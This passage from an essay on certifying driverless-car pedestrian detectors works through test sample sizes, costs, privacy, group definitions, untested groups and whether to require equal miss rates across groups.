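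The certificate should also expire early. If each volunteer takes part ten times and results for the same person are slightly correlated, a full test of one group needs about 17,200 staged encounters and 1,720 volunteers. Five cars could complete it in 22 working days, so a company that hasn't done so within six months has probably decided not to. If the detector's miss rate is clearly above the interim limit, the regulator shouldn't issue a conditional certificate.

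### Is the delay worth it?

If driverless cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, each month of extra testing leaves more people at risk. A fleet like Waymo's, which drives 4 million miles a week, covers about 52 million miles in three months. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 18 crashes that injure a pedestrian over that distance, and the driverless cars about one. Keeping such a fleet off the road for three months would therefore mean roughly 16 more of these crashes.

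That objection is serious if testing takes years, but less so if it takes weeks. Under the compromise plan, the tester would stage a total of about 120,000 encounters for seven groups, with some 12,000 volunteers. Twenty cars could do this in 38 working days. At $200 per volunteer (an invented fee), the payments would total $2.4 million. Staff, cars and test sites would add to that, but a company preparing to put thousands of cars on the road could afford it. The other thirteen groups are common enough to find on the street while human drivers are at the wheel.

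Small companies, and those that update their detectors every month, would find the cost harder to bear. A regulator could run a shared test site and keep a large pool of volunteers, with each company paying only part of the cost. It could also let a company start with a small fleet while the test continues, under the same conditions as for a missing group.

Regulators already accept long delays for other reasons. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking standard from 2029 to 2031 because current systems struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency had estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, so a two-year delay could mean about 700 more deaths, though the number will be lower if manufacturers improve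 their systems before the deadline.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the postponement "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd because the government is trying to speed up the rollout of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Tests for rare groups had nothing to do with the delay, since the standard doesn't contain any.

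### Privacy and disputed categories

The tester needs to know people's age, skin tone and disability, but many people would rather not have a car company record these. In the EU, data about health and ethnic origin has special legal protection. People a car films on the street usually can't give consent, but volunteers at a test site can, and parents can consent for young children.

The plan can keep the amount of personal data small. The outside organisation needs the recordings only until it has finished the test and any appeal. The public needs only the number of encounters and misses for each group, and the developer never needs to see the test recordings. Blurring faces is a common precaution, but it may change the results if the tester does it before running the detector. She should run the detector on the original recordings, then blur any she keeps.

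Categories are harder to settle. Someone has to decide where "dark" skin begins, whether a mobility scooter counts as a wheelchair, and how to classify people who are neither male nor female. Every choice will leave some people feeling misdescribed. The choice can also change the result, as the oximeter studies showed.

For detection, physical descriptions such as height, seated posture and skin lightness are often more useful than social ones, because they are closer to what the sensors record and a tester can measure them. But people may have good reason to ask about a social category. If disabled people want to know whether a car is safe for them, a table of results by seated height isn't an adequate answer. The regulator should choose the list of groups after consulting the people in them, and publish the definitions.

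If the tester can't tell which of two groups a person belongs to, such as skin tone 7 or 8, she can count a miss in both groups but a successful detection in neither. This makes both measured miss rates a little too high, but it also removes the developer's incentive to argue about labels after a miss. If borderline cases are common, a good detector may fail the test, and the tester should then improve the labelling.

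NHTSA's reason for not using wheelchair dummies, the lack of an agreed standard, doesn't apply to this plan. The agency needs a standard dummy because cars may hit it and every laboratory must be able to repeat the test. In the running example, a human driver stops the car, so the tester can use real people with their own wheelchairs, and the variety of wheelchairs is an advantage.

### Groups nobody listed

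No list of groups can be complete. The list of twenty leaves out people pushing bicycles, as the woman killed in Tempe was doing. It also leaves out people carrying ladders, lying in the road or wearing costumes.

A random sample of pedestrians gives some protection to groups the test plan doesn't list, but it is a poor substitute for testing a group by name. Suppose the tester adds 50,000 randomly chosen pedestrians and the detector misses ten. The upper confidence bound on the overall miss rate is then 0.034%. If all the misses come from one unlisted group that makes up 1% of pedestrians, that group's miss rate could be as high as 3.4%, or 34 times the limit. Only a group that includes at least a third of all pedestrians would be certain to meet the limit.

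The misses are a better guide to what the list leaves out. A detector that passes the full plan with a miss rate of 0.02% will miss about 47 people in 237,000 encounters. Suppose five of the 47 were pushing bicycles, although only 1% of the people in the test were. Chance would produce at least five in about one of every 8,000 tests. But an analyst who searches hundreds of features will find a few surprising ones by luck, as with the star signs in the aspirin trial. The tester should therefore collect new encounters with people pushing bicycles and add this group to the list for the next version.

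Other people should be able to add to the list. A disability organisation, a road workers' union or a parent who has seen a near miss may know of a problem long before it appears in the data. The regulator could require companies to answer such reports with a short staged test. A test of 299 encounters would reveal most severe failures, since a detector that misses 2% of a group has only a 0.2% chance of completing it without a miss.

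### A safety limit or equal rates?

A detector that meets the limit for everyone may still miss wheelchair users several times as often as other people. Wheelchair users didn't agree to that extra risk, and many of them can't use the taxis that create it. Some people would therefore want the certificate to require equal miss rates as well.

No test can prove that two groups have exactly the same miss rate, so the requirement would need a margin. For example, it could say that no group may have more than twice the miss rate of a comparison group. If both groups' true rates are the same, the test needs about 26 misses in each group for 80% power. At a miss rate of 0.02%, that takes about 129,000 encounters per group, eleven times as many as the safety limit requires. Testing a better detector would take even more encounters, because misses would be rarer.

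Such a requirement could also encourage choices that are bad for pedestrians. A developer could pass by making the detector worse for adults, or could reject an update that cuts the miss rate by 90% for adults without wheelchairs and by half for everyone else.

The certificate should therefore depend only on the safety limit, and the published results should show the miss rate and upper bound for each group. If the system consistently does worse for one group, the regulator can ask the company what it would cost to reduce that group's risk, and require the company to do so if the cost is reasonable. The regulator can also lower the limit for everyone as detectors improve. The ratio between two groups' miss rates may stay the same, but the largest possible difference between them will shrink.
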